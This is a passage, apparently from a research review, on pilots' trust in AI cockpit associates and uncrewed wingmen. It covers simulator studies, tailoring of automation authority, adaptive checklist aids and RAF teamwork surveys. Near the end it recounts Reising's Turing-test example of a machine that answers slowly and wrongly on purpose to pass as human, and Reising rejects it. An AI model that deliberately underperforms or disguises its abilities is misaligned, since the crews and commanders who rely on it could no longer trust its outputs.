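The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the evidence that accuracy affects trust. In the paper's description of the missions, the one that started well had three accurate recommendations out of five, while the one that started badly had two. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect the number of accurate recommendations rather than their order. The paper's summary of the design swaps the labels of two missions, which gives the one that started well only two accurate recommendations. The labels in the description are probably right, because the trust scores make sense only with them.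 A cleaner experiment would use the same number of accurate recommendations in both missions and change only their order.

The study also gave participants prompt, correct feedback on every decision, which combat rarely provides. A pilot who attacks a radar site and flies on may not learn for hours whether it was a decoy. Without feedback, trust might change much more slowly, or depend on rumour instead of the AI's performance.

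Pilots had a higher general tendency to trust technology than novices, scoring 3.96 out of 5 against 3.58. That runs against the idea that flying makes people sceptical. But the pilots averaged 50 years old and the novices about 33, so age could explain the difference instead of flying experience. The researchers worked for the training company CAE, which also funded them. They lost much of their physiological data because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. They found a small difference in heart rate around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right, but call the link between heart rate and trust preliminary.

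In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone standing in for future wingmen. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that an executive at General Atomics, which makes the drone, admitted how hard it is to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. A test in February 2026 replaced the tablet setup with software running on the F-22 and a new pilot interface. The change matters for measuring trust as well as for comfort, since a pilot may stop using a good wingman just because it is awkward to command.

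In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44, one of the wingmen the Air Force is developing, from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The following month, Stassis (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*) described several wingmen flying in formation and practising long-range air combat under Shield AI's Hivemind software.

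Exercises may give researchers a better opportunity to study trust, because ordinary crews fly in them. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that the MQ-28 flew alongside crewed American and allied aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise of June and July 2026. Later in July, the Air Force unit that develops ways of using the wingmen flew the YFQ-44A alongside crewed aircraft in Nevada. Official testers collected data there, but Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) mainly lists assessments of ground procedures, such as refuelling, weapons loading and relaunch. These procedures determine whether a base can operate the aircraft, but to learn whether pilots trust it, testers would also need to log each order a pilot changed or repeated, and why.

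### Reading about a teammate or practising with it

If pilots' trust depends on experience, their first hours with an AI associate matter, and an air force can choose how to use those hours. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared two ways of introducing people to an AI teammate against giving no introduction. They recruited 60 university students and staff, all with some video game experience, and put 20 in each group.

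In the game, the participant flew one aircraft and a rule-based program flew another. Together they had four minutes to identify as many targets as possible and the hostile ones' weapons. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range. The program's aircraft resisted damage better, so it made sense to give it the more dangerous job. Participants could let the program set its own priorities, set them for it, or direct it point by point.

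The first group read a six-page document about the program's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. The second group flew a practice round with the program, while the others practised alone. The third group learned only how to give commands. Everyone then flew four scored rounds. The researchers measured scores, choice of control mode and awareness of the situation. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires on workload and trust and took a three-question quiz on what the program would do.

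| | Document | Practice round | No introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz answers correct, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither introduction raised average scores, and the differences in quiz results and in the spread of scores were not statistically reliable. The two groups that received an introduction sent the program to identify weapons more often than the group without one, especially in the first two rounds. The group without an introduction moved in the same direction later, so an introduction mostly saved people the time it took to discover a sensible division of work. That could help in a cockpit, where a poor division of work might hurt somebody on early flights.

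The document also made people cautious. Many who read it left all the dangerous work to the program and kept their own aircraft undamaged, which earned about 1,300 points a round. Higher scores required finishing early, and the program could not identify every weapon alone in the time available. Players who took some of the risk could score higher, though many lost more points from damage than they gained. This caution may not be a fault in military aviation, since the Air Force wants uncrewed wingmen partly to take risks in place of pilots.

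People who had flown with the program in an unscored practice round used its automatic mode more, and eight of them called the mode effective, compared with two in the other groups combined. Six people in the other groups said they did not understand the mode and would not risk trying it in a scored round. The threshold account explains this well. Little is at stake in practice, so the threshold is low, and people try the system and learn what it can do. Once the stakes rise, those who have not tried it may never do so, and their trust will stay low however good the system is.

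Practice did not teach people everything. One quiz question asked whether the program would fly to a single nearby target or to a distant cluster. The practice group got 47% right, when guessing would give 50%, and the readers got 60%. People can learn an aircraft's habits by watching it fly without learning the rule behind them. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration.

Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the program's formulas too complicated to be useful during play. The program switched to another area on its own only if that area had at least seven more targets than the next. Fewer than half of each group answered correctly when asked about a difference of six. Among participants who had an introduction, those with experience of AI averaged 1.45 on the quiz, against 2.11 for the rest.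 Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced participants applied what they knew of other systems.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to experiment. Their study did not test that combination, and its participants were not aircrew. The teammate also followed fixed rules and behaved consistently, so participants did not learn how it would fail. Airline pilots in the 1990s with about 1,000 hours on the 737-300 still had gaps in their knowledge that only unusual events revealed. An introduction to an AI associate should probably include flights on which it goes wrong, in a simulator where taking over late does no harm.

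## Tailoring the associate to the individual pilot

Pilots who are introduced to the same associate in the same way may still use it differently. One might hand over the radio calls and keep control of the route, while another does the opposite. An air force can train everyone to work the same way, or it can tailor the associate by fitting its behaviour, displays or authority to a particular pilot or crew.

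### What can be tailored, and by whom

Display style is the easiest thing to tailor. It covers which symbols appear, where windows open and whether messages come as speech or text. Authority covers what the associate may do without asking. An associate also has a model of the pilot, which is its software's assumptions about how this person works, which tasks they do well and how busy they currently are. An awkwardly placed window wastes a few seconds, while a wrong authority level may leave a task undone. A wrong model of the pilot can cause either problem, and the pilot may not know the model exists.

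Style also includes how the associate handles the aircraft. Wang and colleagues list human-like driving as one factor that affected trust in Ribbit's autopilot. A choice of taxiing styles might have prevented some of the impatient test pilot's takeovers.

Automation is adaptable if the pilot changes it and adaptive if it changes itself. Only the example in the bottom right corner of the table is invented.

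| | The pilot changes it (adaptable) | The system changes it (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Display style | A fighter pilot turns on the chevrons that show an automatic recovery approaching | A training system replaces text with a pointing hand when the pilot seems overloaded |
| Authority | A pilot decides before take-off that re-routing will need approval | The Munich associate completes a checklist when it estimates that the pilot is too busy |
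| Model of the pilot | A helicopter pilot corrects the inferred task by pressing a button | An associate learns from past flights that this pilot starts the landing checks early |

Some schemes combine the two, as PACT does with its rules agreed before take-off.

### Riley's four experiments

Riley's experiments with students and airline pilots, run for a doctorate he finished in 1994, also gave early evidence of how much people differ. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes the game Riley used. Players sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting a marker that kept drifting off its target. Automation could take over the sorting, and Riley set its accuracy at either 90% or 50%, which is no better than chance.

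| Experiment | Players | What Riley varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | Workload, uncertainty of the task, reliability of the automation | Students favoured manual control and soon stopped using automation that failed |
| 2 | Students | What players knew beforehand about how the automation behaved | Trust and uncertainty both affected use, but differently at first, during a failure and after recovery |
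| 3 | Airline pilots | The same as in experiment 1 | Over a third kept the automation on throughout its failures |
| 4 | Airline pilots | The cost of errors | Higher risk made pilots rely on the automation less after its second failure |

The third experiment repeated the procedure of the first, so the contrast between pilots and students is not due to a different game. Miller and Riley call the pilots strongly biased in favour of automation. Airline pilots work with systems that rarely fail, and their habit of relying on automation may have carried over to a game in which failures were common. Leaving the automation on also let them concentrate on the marker, though this was hardly worth it if half the characters went into the wrong category.

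Riley also recorded each player's attitude to automation, confidence in their own skill, accuracy when sorting by hand and willingness to take risks. People varied widely in all four experiments. Each seemed to follow a fairly simple strategy based on a few factors, but the factors differed from person to person. For example, one player might go by the automation's last mistake and another by how tired they felt.

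Averages can hide this kind of variety. Riley's experiments showed no overall effect of workload, which could mean that nobody took it into account, or that some people used the automation more when they were busy while others used it less. In the second case, a designer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that workload doesn't matter to either group.

Accounts of how the students behaved conflict. Gawron writes that 35% of them used the automation in normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and that these shares did not fall after it failed. Miller and Riley say that students quickly stopped using the automation after it failed and that workload made no difference. Miller and Riley's summary dates from 1994, while Gawron worked from a chapter Riley published in 1996, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the data. Both report that about a third of the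 pilots kept using the automation after it failed, so that result is safer to use than the contrast with students.

In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley named trust, workload and risk among the influences on whether people use it. They wrote that these influences interact and that individuals differ widely, so it is hard to predict whether a given person will use a given system.

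### Learning plans from pilots

Miller and Riley concluded that it would be impossible to field a "generalized" associate that gave substantial help, because individual operators differ too much. Any fielded system would have to be easy to modify, for units as well as individuals, since standard procedures also vary by place and team.

One way to modify an associate is to let it learn from pilots. Miller and Riley's firm, Honeywell, tried this with the Pilot's Associate in a programme called Learning Systems for Pilot Aiding, which ran for three and a half years with funding from the US Air Force's Wright Laboratories. The software searched simulator data for cases where a pilot had achieved a goal the associate already had by using a plan it lacked. It used a model of cause and effect to work out why the pilot's actions had succeeded, then generalised the explanation to similar situations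 and wrote it as a new plan for the associate's tactics planner. A second program worked out what information a pilot would need while carrying out the plan, so that the displays could show it.

Suppose a pilot escapes a missile site by dropping behind a ridge, but the associate knows only how to jam the radar or turn away. The software could work out from the recording that the ridge blocked the radar's view, and propose the same manoeuvre wherever the terrain allows it. It would not need hundreds of examples, because its model of cause and effect already covers radars and hills.

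The programme gave the associate a branch of tactics it had lacked, mainly for defeating missile sites. Developing a new plan took about an hour instead of a week. Human raters consistently judged the lists of information to be as accurate as human engineers' lists, and more complete and consistent.

The software tailored the associate to pilots as a group. It added what one pilot had done to everybody's associate, with no record of who preferred it. The same method could keep separate plans for each squadron or pilot, but it would then need a better rule for what to copy. It learned from cases where the pilot reached the goal, and pilots sometimes reach a goal by luck. An instructor could catch bad plans before they went into an aircraft, because the software stored its reasoning in a form that people could inspect and change.

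### The settings page that nobody used

All eight pilots in the 1998 simulator trials of the Army's helicopter associate left every display function on, though they could have switched functions off on a page named TAILOR. Miller says this page was available both before and during the missions. If Miller and Riley were right, pilots should have wanted to adjust the associate once they had it.

So no pilot found a function annoying enough to remove, even the one whose average rating fell short of the team's target. The effort of changing settings mid-mission cannot fully explain this, because the pilots could have changed them before take-off.

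The result is still weak evidence against tailoring. Pilots could only switch a function on or off on the page, so one who wanted the map to zoom a little less had to choose between the full effect and none. Every function was on by default, and people often keep default settings. The pilots had known the system for only two weeks, and some preferences take longer to form.

Some tailoring may also have happened before a mission, when a designer recorded pilots' preferences for symbols, window positions, whether information came by screen or sound, and who should do each task. Miller does not say whether these were each pilot's own preferences or those of pilots in general. If they were each pilot's own, the pilots may have left the functions on because someone had already adjusted the functions to suit them.

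Eight pilots is also a small sample. Even if a quarter of Army pilots would normally switch something off, there would be a one-in-ten chance that eight pilots picked at random would all leave everything on. The two members of each crew may have influenced each other as well.

The trials also could not show whether pilots want to tailor authority, because the simulation left out the division of tasks between crew and automation. A pilot may accept a standard map and still want to choose whether the crew or the automation sends the radio reports. A more revealing trial would start half the crews with every function off and record which functions they turned on.

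### Preference and competence

A settings page lets pilots choose what they like, which may differ from what helps them. Suppose an associate can do two tasks, A and B, that come up equally often. It gets A right 90% of the time and B right 60%. One pilot gets each task right 75% of the time, and another gets each right 55%. The table shows how often each pilot and the associate together get a task right.

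| Who does the tasks | Pilot who manages 75% | Pilot who manages 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot does both | 75% | 55% |
| The associate does both | 75% | 75% |
| The associate does A and the pilot does B | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| The associate does B and the pilot does A | 67.5% | 57.5% |

The better pilot should delegate only A, and the weaker pilot should delegate both. The better pilot falls 7.5 points short of the best arrangement whether they refuse all help or accept all of it. An experimenter who measured only how much automation the pilot used would put these two mistakes at opposite ends of the scale.

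The associate can be tailored to each pilot's preference or to their competence. If both pilots ask to keep both tasks and the associate follows their preference, the better pilot loses 7.5 points and the weaker one loses 20. Tailoring to competence gives each pilot the arrangement that works best, even if they would prefer another. The weaker pilot might object to handing over task B, with some justification, since the associate is only slightly better at it.

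A pilot's preferences are a reasonable guide to display style, where a poor choice does little harm and the pilot will soon notice it. For the associate's authority, preferences are better used to rule out arrangements the pilot hates than to choose among the rest. Such a pilot may switch the associate off entirely and lose its help with other tasks too.

The figures are based on the assumptions that all errors matter equally, that the pilot does no better at B when relieved of A, and that nobody catches the associate's mistakes. But a wrong route may matter far more than a late radio call. If the better pilot checked the associate's work on B and caught half the errors, B would be done correctly 80% of the time, and that pilot should delegate both tasks after all. The best setting therefore depends on how well a pilot checks a task as well as how well they do it, and these are different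 skills.

Competence also changes during a flight. The two columns could describe one pilot, fresh in the morning and tired at night. An adaptive associate would take over task B as the pilot tired, while an adaptable one would keep the morning's setting unless the pilot changed it. In this example, the automatic change gains only 2.5 points, a small benefit given the risk that the pilot doesn't notice it. If exhaustion cut the pilot to 30%, the change would gain 15 points. Adaptive authority is easiest to justify for large drops in ability, most extremely when a fighter pilot loses consciousness and Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft.

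### Learning what a pilot can do

Tailoring the associate to a pilot's competence requires measuring that competence, and a few flights are not enough to measure it well. A pilot who gets task B right 75% of the time has about a one-in-ten chance of getting 12 or fewer out of 20 right, which would make them look no better than the associate. A crew may need years to encounter 20 real diversions.

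Air traffic researchers also had too little data per person when they tried to learn individual preferences. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden each solve 36 simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close together. They planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions so that it could give advice in that person's style. The network had to sort solutions into 16 categories, with about two examples for each, and the personal models did not learn well enough. The researchers instead built the personal models by looking for consistent patterns in how each controller handled repeated conflicts. They had enough data to train a network on the whole group.

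The controllers came back four to six weeks later and received advice from their personal model, the group model or a model that ignored human preferences and looked for the best solution. The type of advice affected how they resolved the conflicts, how readily they accepted the advice and how far they agreed with it. Controllers also responded better to the optimised advice when it aimed for a distance between aircraft close to their own preference. This suggests that matching a person's preferred safety margin may provide much of the benefit of a personal model. Pilots could set such a margin themselves, for instance as a minimum fuel reserve or a distance to keep from a missile site. The associate would not have to learn it, and the pilot would know exactly which value the associate was using.

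A person also has to be consistent before software can learn their habits. Westin and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12 novices each trained a personal model. These models predicted individual solutions better than a model trained on everyone, and they worked best for people who solved conflicts the same way each time.

Even an exact match does not guarantee acceptance. In an earlier project, 16 controllers received replays of their own solutions, disguised so that they would not recognise them. They accepted these replays more often, and responded to them faster, than other advice. But some controllers rejected their own solutions, believing that a machine had produced them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons with 14 controllers: inconsistency in how they solved problems, a bias against the source,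 and the way the display presented the advice. If the bias is real, tailoring the content of advice will not win over a pilot who distrusts machines in general.

Matching advice to a person's habits may also make them check it less carefully. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which describes the same research programme as the 34-controller study, uses the term "confusing AI" for advice that users consider right but cannot explain. A pilot has little reason to question such advice, and it can be wrong whenever the pilot's habit is wrong. An associate that had learned to prefer long runways from the pilots in NASA's early simulator experiment would have repeated the choices that led some of them to crash, and it would probably still have received excellent acceptance ratings.

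Questionnaires offer a quicker way to sort pilots, but the evidence for them is mixed. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a 20-item scale of their potential for complacency, then monitored an automated system for failures while doing a tracking task and a fuel task by hand. Students who scored above the median did worse at both monitoring and tracking. The tracking task was not automated, so the scale may have picked out people who were less attentive rather than more trusting of automation.

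Military aviators gave less encouraging results. In the Army laboratory's experiment on stated trust, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), the 17 aviators also completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. Their answers predicted the trust they reported after each trial but not how much they used the automation. Age and flying hours did not predict how well they performed. With 17 people the study could have missed a modest effect, but a squadron would be unwise to set the associate's authority levels from a questionnaire.

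Several researchers would have the associate keep its own running estimate of the pilot. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a Chinese review, proposes that an AI system monitor a person's state, patterns of behaviour and performance, and use them to model how far it can trust that person. In the worked example, the associate would use this model to decide which column the pilot belongs in. The review's experiments on calibrating trust used automated driving, and the model of the human remains a proposal. Building it would be limited by the same shortage of examples as the air traffic study. Pilots might also object to software that grades them, especially if their commanders could read the grades.

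### Help the pilot starts and help the system starts

Ranes and colleagues also compared help that pilots requested with help that the system offered. In each of four five-minute trials, the pilots did four tasks at once: watching gauges, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. They could switch on automation for any task at any time. If performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested automating that task.

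Without a prompt, aviators chose automation for managing fuel in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for the radio in only 25 and for the gauges in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

Automation that the aviators started themselves was more strongly associated with the total time they left it on (0.31 in the statistical model) than automation they accepted after a prompt (0.19). Ranes and colleagues see this as a sign that control over the automation encourages people to keep using it. They recommend designs that leave the choice to the operator and add prompts when workload is high.

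The comparison is flawed because a prompt appeared only after performance had slipped, which left prompted automation less of the five minutes to run. People who switch on automation without a prompt have also already decided that they want it. A fairer test would offer the same help at the same moment, with the aviator choosing it in half the trials and the system starting it in the others.

The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This is a problem for adaptable authority, which depends on pilots knowing where the associate is strong. In the worked example, the associate's two tasks differed by 30 points in reliability, and a pilot who didn't notice the difference would have no basis for delegating only A. A settings page could show the associate's record on each task next to that task's switch.

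The opposite approach is to have the machine do all the adapting. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *AdaptiveCoPilot*, which guides pilots through a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. A forehead sensor measured changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software used these to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. The software accounted for each person's capacity, so the same level of effort could count as overload for one pilot and not for another. A language model then chose how much detail to give and whether to present it as text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing to the right switch. Overloaded pilots got mainly the hand, while underloaded pilots got more information in more forms.

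Wen and colleagues had eight licensed pilots complete a checklist in three ways. In the first, pilots had only the paper checklist and an alert when they made an error. In the other two, a system gave them tips, either in a form chosen at random or adapted to the pilot. The pilots' working memory was in the desired state more often with adaptive guidance than with either alternative. Random guidance did better than adaptive guidance for perception, and there was no difference for attention.

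The pilots made the fewest errors with no guidance, about 36% fewer than with the adaptive version. Adaptive and random guidance produced similar numbers of errors, so fitting the tips to the pilot's brain activity did not prevent mistakes. The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times with the adaptive system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues suggest that pilots concentrated harder when they had only the paper list and became complacent with the tips.

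The interviews gave a more favorable impression. One pilot said the system seemed to know exactly when to provide the next step, and another described its changes between forms of help as natural. Relying on such comments would have meant choosing the version that produced more errors. The study is small and concerns a checklist on the ground, so it cannot show that adaptive guidance harms pilots in general. It does show that keeping a pilot's sensor-measured workload in the ideal range is a different goal from helping the pilot do the task correctly.

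Wen and colleagues list unpredictability among the drawbacks of adapting, along with a loss of autonomy if changes come too often. Before building their system, they interviewed three experienced pilots, who wanted it to act as a flexible safety assistant. One, a retired fighter pilot, warned against imposing a single approach on people with different flying styles and endurance. This supports tailoring, but not necessarily in the middle of a task. An associate could learn during a flight but change only between flights, with the changes listed in the briefing, so that the pilot would work with the same system from take-off to landing.

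### Standard cockpits and shared ones

If personal settings travel with the pilot, every aircraft of a type will behave the same way for that person, even though such settings seem to undermine the standard display formats of military cockpits. The airline pilots who flew three versions of the 737-300's software had a worse problem, because the version depended on the aircraft and they could not take their own with them.

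Personal settings would create problems for people other than the pilot. An instructor who knows one version of the associate could not be sure what a student's version would do. An accident investigator would need a record of the settings on the day. Engineers would struggle to test the system at all, because ten tasks, each set to one of PACT's six levels, give about 60 million combinations. A practical compromise is to offer a small number of tested profiles. In the worked example, two of the four possible arrangements are enough to give both pilots their best result.

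Tailoring is harder when two people share a cockpit. Suppose a helicopter's pilot lets the associate radio enemy sightings without asking, while the copilot wants to approve each one. They swap tasks in mid-mission, as helicopter crews do. If the setting stays with the task, the copilot may find that a message has gone out unapproved. If it follows the person, the associate waits for approval, but the pilot is used to automatic reports and does not know it needs approval.

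The associate could apply the more cautious of the two settings to any task that both crew members might do. That would work for radio reports, where a delay of a few seconds rarely matters, but it would be dangerous for chaff and flares, because it might leave too little time to act. For urgent tasks, the crew would have to agree on one setting in the briefing, and one of them would have to accept a setting they didn't choose.

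The crew also need to know whose wishes the associate is carrying out. Miller and Riley pointed out that it may sometimes have to give one crewmember an instruction in order to help the other. They wanted it to make clear whether it was relaying an order from the senior crewmember or making a suggestion of its own. A copilot who confused the two might carry out a suggestion without checking it, or ignore an order.

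## What makes an electronic crewmember a teammate

An associate that passed orders between two crewmembers, as Miller and Riley imagined, would do part of a human crewmember's job. Listeners at the US Air Force talks of 1987 asked whether that would make an associate a member of the team. British military psychologists approached the question by working out which qualities good crews have, then asking aircrew how far their cockpits had those qualities.

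### Goals, resources, structure and processes

At the 1990 workshop, Steve Selcon and Robert Taylor presented a model of teamwork adapted from the social psychology of small groups. In their model, a team has goals and needs resources to reach them. Its structure determines who does what and who has authority, and its processes are the ways its members communicate and interact. A team's results also affect how it works. If it misses its goals, it may bring in more expertise, and as its members learn, they may divide the work differently.

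Taylor and Selcon then broke each part into five qualities that people could rate. Their questionnaire appears in *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of an Edinburgh symposium held by AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research.

| Part of the model | The five qualities |
|---|---|
| Goals | Clear objectives, shared understanding of them, awareness when they change, importance to the mission, a high chance of success |
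| Resources | Enough expertise, readiness to use it, variety, compatibility, the ability to add more |
| Structure | Organisation around the objectives, easy access to resources, cohesion, sharing out tasks as the work goes on, degrees of independence |
| Processes | Several channels of communication, two-way flow of information, shared initiative, common knowledge, trust |

Selcon and Taylor distinguished ordinary goals from meta-goals, which support the mission without being part of it, such as keeping the pilot aware of the situation. An associate that handled fuel, threats and timing without informing the pilot might meet every mission goal but not this meta-goal.

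Authority is harder still, because in small groups the member through whom most information passes is the most likely to lead and to be seen as the leader. Selcon and Taylor therefore expected teams to work best when one member both holds formal authority and controls the information. But an associate that merges the sensor data and chooses what each screen shows controls much of the information, while the pilot holds command. The pilot could have formal authority, as the aircrew at Cambridge insisted, and still mostly follow the machine.

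### The Tornado and the Harrier

Five specialists tried the questionnaire first, using it to compare older aircraft and planning systems with newer ones, for example a Piper light aircraft with an Airbus A320. The newer systems generally had more of the qualities listed under goals, resources and structure, but hardly more of those under processes. The Tornado scored unusually high on processes for an older aircraft, largely because its pilot and navigator talk to each other.

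Five people's ratings were too few for statistical tests, so Taylor and Selcon interviewed 20 Royal Air Force aircrew based in Germany, who flew either the two-seat Tornado or the single-seat Harrier. The interviews covered four situations, including an attack by a fighter on the way to the target and worsening weather that forced a low-level formation up into cloud. For each situation, the researchers asked the aircrew for an example of either good or bad teamwork and had them rate it from 1 to 7 on all 20 qualities. Harrier pilots rated their teamwork with the cockpit systems, while Tornado aircrew rated their teamwork with the other crewmember and the systems together.

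The two aircraft differed reliably on only four qualities, all of them processes.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Harrier | Tornado | Bad teamwork, both aircraft | Good teamwork, both aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.10 | 5.54 | 4.10 | 5.92 |
| Shared initiative | 2.84 | 4.85 | 3.22 | 4.87 |
| Two-way flow of information | 3.80 | 4.83 | 3.35 | 5.49 |
| Common knowledge | 3.75 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 5.42 |

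Ratings for having enough expertise were close (4.68 for the Harrier and 5.00 for the Tornado), so Harrier pilots apparently did not think their systems incompetent. They lacked a partner that would give them information, sometimes take the lead and understand the situation as they did. Their trust across good and bad examples combined was no higher than the average for bad examples alone.

The aircrew picked their examples to fit the word "good" or "bad", so unsurprisingly good teamwork scored higher on every quality. The analysis found only two underlying factors in the answers, which suggests that people were not making 20 separate judgements. The Tornado ratings also combine the navigator with the equipment, and the two aircraft differ in much more than the number of seats. So the study shows that trust was lower where the pilot had no human partner, but not that an associate would raise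 it to the same level.

Taylor and his colleagues later used the averages for good and bad teamwork as benchmarks for their experiment with 12 staff on uncooperative aiding, and the comparison appears in Taylor and Reising's 1994 proceedings. The staff's ratings of the human-computer team fell between the two benchmarks on 18 of the 20 qualities. The other two, variety of expertise and cohesion, fell below the benchmark for bad teamwork. Ratings were relatively good for goals but poor for structure and processes. The low score for variety makes sense, because the computer did nothing its partner could not do by hand. The benchmarks are not a pure measure of human crews, though, because the Harrier pilots contributed to them. Office staff may also use a rating scale differently from aircrew recalling a low-level attack.

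### The trust a decision demands

Taylor had earlier studied trust in Tornado crews for the 1988 workshop by having tactical decisions rated on factors that might affect it. He distinguished the demand for trust, which is how much a decision requires, from the supply, which is how much exists. Demand rose with the risk and the probability of bad consequences. Supply depended on how much judgement and awareness the decision required of the other person, and on how much doubt surrounded it. A risky decision that also needs fine judgement therefore demands a lot of trust when little is available.

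This helps explain what aircrew told Davies about the Mission Management Aid. Re-routing and the release of chaff and flares are both risky to get wrong, but only re-routing also requires much judgement, and most of the aircrew kept that task for themselves. The threshold account that Wang and colleagues applied to Ribbit's aircraft compares trust with demand in much the same way, but it does less to explain why trust is so low for some tasks.

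The gap between the trust supplied and the trust demanded may also widen as the stakes rise. In the experiment with 12 staff, people who thought relying on the computer had more severe consequences reported supplying less trust. This is a correlation among a few people playing a computer game. If it also holds in combat, crews would trust an associate least in the situations that demand the most trust.

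The pilots whom Hicks and Ross interviewed for the 1990 workshop doubted that seeing the premises behind a machine's decision would increase their trust in it. They expected trust to grow when the system repeatedly "got it more right" than the pilot, and full acceptance to come only when that reputation reached the next generation of pilots. A system can earn this trust in its record of performance without being a teammate. But the pilots also wanted the system to act more like a good colleague under high workload, by ranking incoming information and holding it back until it would not distract them. In Taylor and Reising's 1990 proceedings, Hicks and Ross cautioned that their sample was small and possibly more wary of automation than younger pilots would be.

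### What a Tornado crew says in flight

In another paper for the 1994 workshop, Lucas, Selcon and colleagues examined the processes directly by counting what crews said. They used video of five pilots and five navigators flying in a Tornado simulator. Each crew flew two ground attacks, met threats on the way and finally faced an emergency. The crews did not know that anyone would analyse their talk.

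The researchers sorted every remark into one of five types. A statement is an unprompted report of the situation, such as the fuel remaining. An assertion is an unprompted declaration that someone is taking or should take an action. A question is a request for information, a confirmation is a reply that supplies it, and a discussion is a joint examination of a problem.

Statements outnumbered the other four types of remark combined. Navigators averaged 11.9 remarks of each type and pilots 5.8, or about 60 and 29 remarks a mission in total. With so few crews, this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical reliability (p = 0.0505), so the two-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. Lucas and colleagues add that it may be peculiar to the Tornado, since a crew member who is the only one shown some information has to pass it on.

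The crews never contradicted each other and seldom discussed anything. Lucas and colleagues take this as a sign of high trust. They may be right, but a pilot who trusted a navigator too much would also raise no objections.

To match this exchange, an associate would have to speak up regularly without being asked. Reporting facts is easy for a computer, but choosing which ones to report is harder. A navigator knows the mission and can tell from the pilot's actions which fact matters now, so 60 remarks from a navigator can be helpful, while 60 automatic messages would be the overload that Davies feared. An associate would need to estimate the pilot's intent well enough to make the same choice. It would also have to update its own picture of the situation from the pilot's 29 remarks, many of which are statements that a system limited to understanding commands would miss.

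Existing associates have parts of this. The four buttons in the Army's helicopter allowed a small two-way exchange, and the Munich associate spoke without being asked when it took over a task. Written advice can also build common knowledge, as Ovenden and Starr found with a prototype aircraft warning system described in Taylor and Reising's 1994 proceedings. In an engine fire, the system listed shutting down the engine along with the steps needed to replace the electrical power the engine had supplied, so the crew could see that its advice covered the consequences of the shutdown. One comment on the system was "It thinks like I do". That likeness is a strong reason for trust if it is real, but a dangerous one if the system shares the crew's blind spots.

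### Must it pass for human?

At the 1994 workshop, John Reising, the US Air Force psychologist who co-edited the proceedings, asked whether the team must pass the Turing test to earn trust. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with unseen respondents, and a machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell it from a person. Reising was thinking mainly of people outside the cockpit, such as commanders, who might distrust a team because they knew one member was a machine. Perhaps they would trust the machine more if it seemed human.

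Reising's answer was no, and he used one of Turing's examples to show why. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The computer waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. It is slow and wrong on purpose, as a person might be, and nobody would want this from an electronic crewmember. He concluded that outsiders come to trust a team that is consistently right, and that the team becomes consistent when each of its members is.

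He therefore recommended limiting the machine's behaviour instead of disguising it. Overall rules, which he called prime directives, would keep it from taking actions that looked illogical to the pilot. He illustrated these with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but noted that the laws would need changes, since a robot forbidden to let humans come to harm would not allow a combat pilot to take off. The pilot would also set the machine's authority for each task before flight. The machine's displays would match the pilot's mental picture of how things work, even if that meant drawing a valve handle for a valve that has none.

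Reising rejected human-like error but still wanted pilots to be able to talk to the machine as a Tornado crew talk to each other, and cited experiments in which software recognised connected speech with 99% accuracy. Human-like conversation and human-like error were easier to separate in 1994. A language model can now converse fluently while making unintended mistakes, which a listener may find harder to suspect than a 30-second pause.

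He thought the ideal relationship was like that between a good manager and his staff. The manager knows enough about the work to foresee problems, stays out of the details, and learns who can act without supervision. Many people would call that a team, although one person is in charge.

### The argument over the word

Selcon and Taylor called teamwork a metaphor, and warned that metaphors both guide and limit designers' thinking. Irving Statler of NASA, who wrote the evaluation of the symposium for AGARD, objected to calling machines intelligent, because simple machines can look intelligent to a naive observer. Yet he too compared the exchange between pilot and machine to communication within a human team. Researchers have since argued over the comparison at length.

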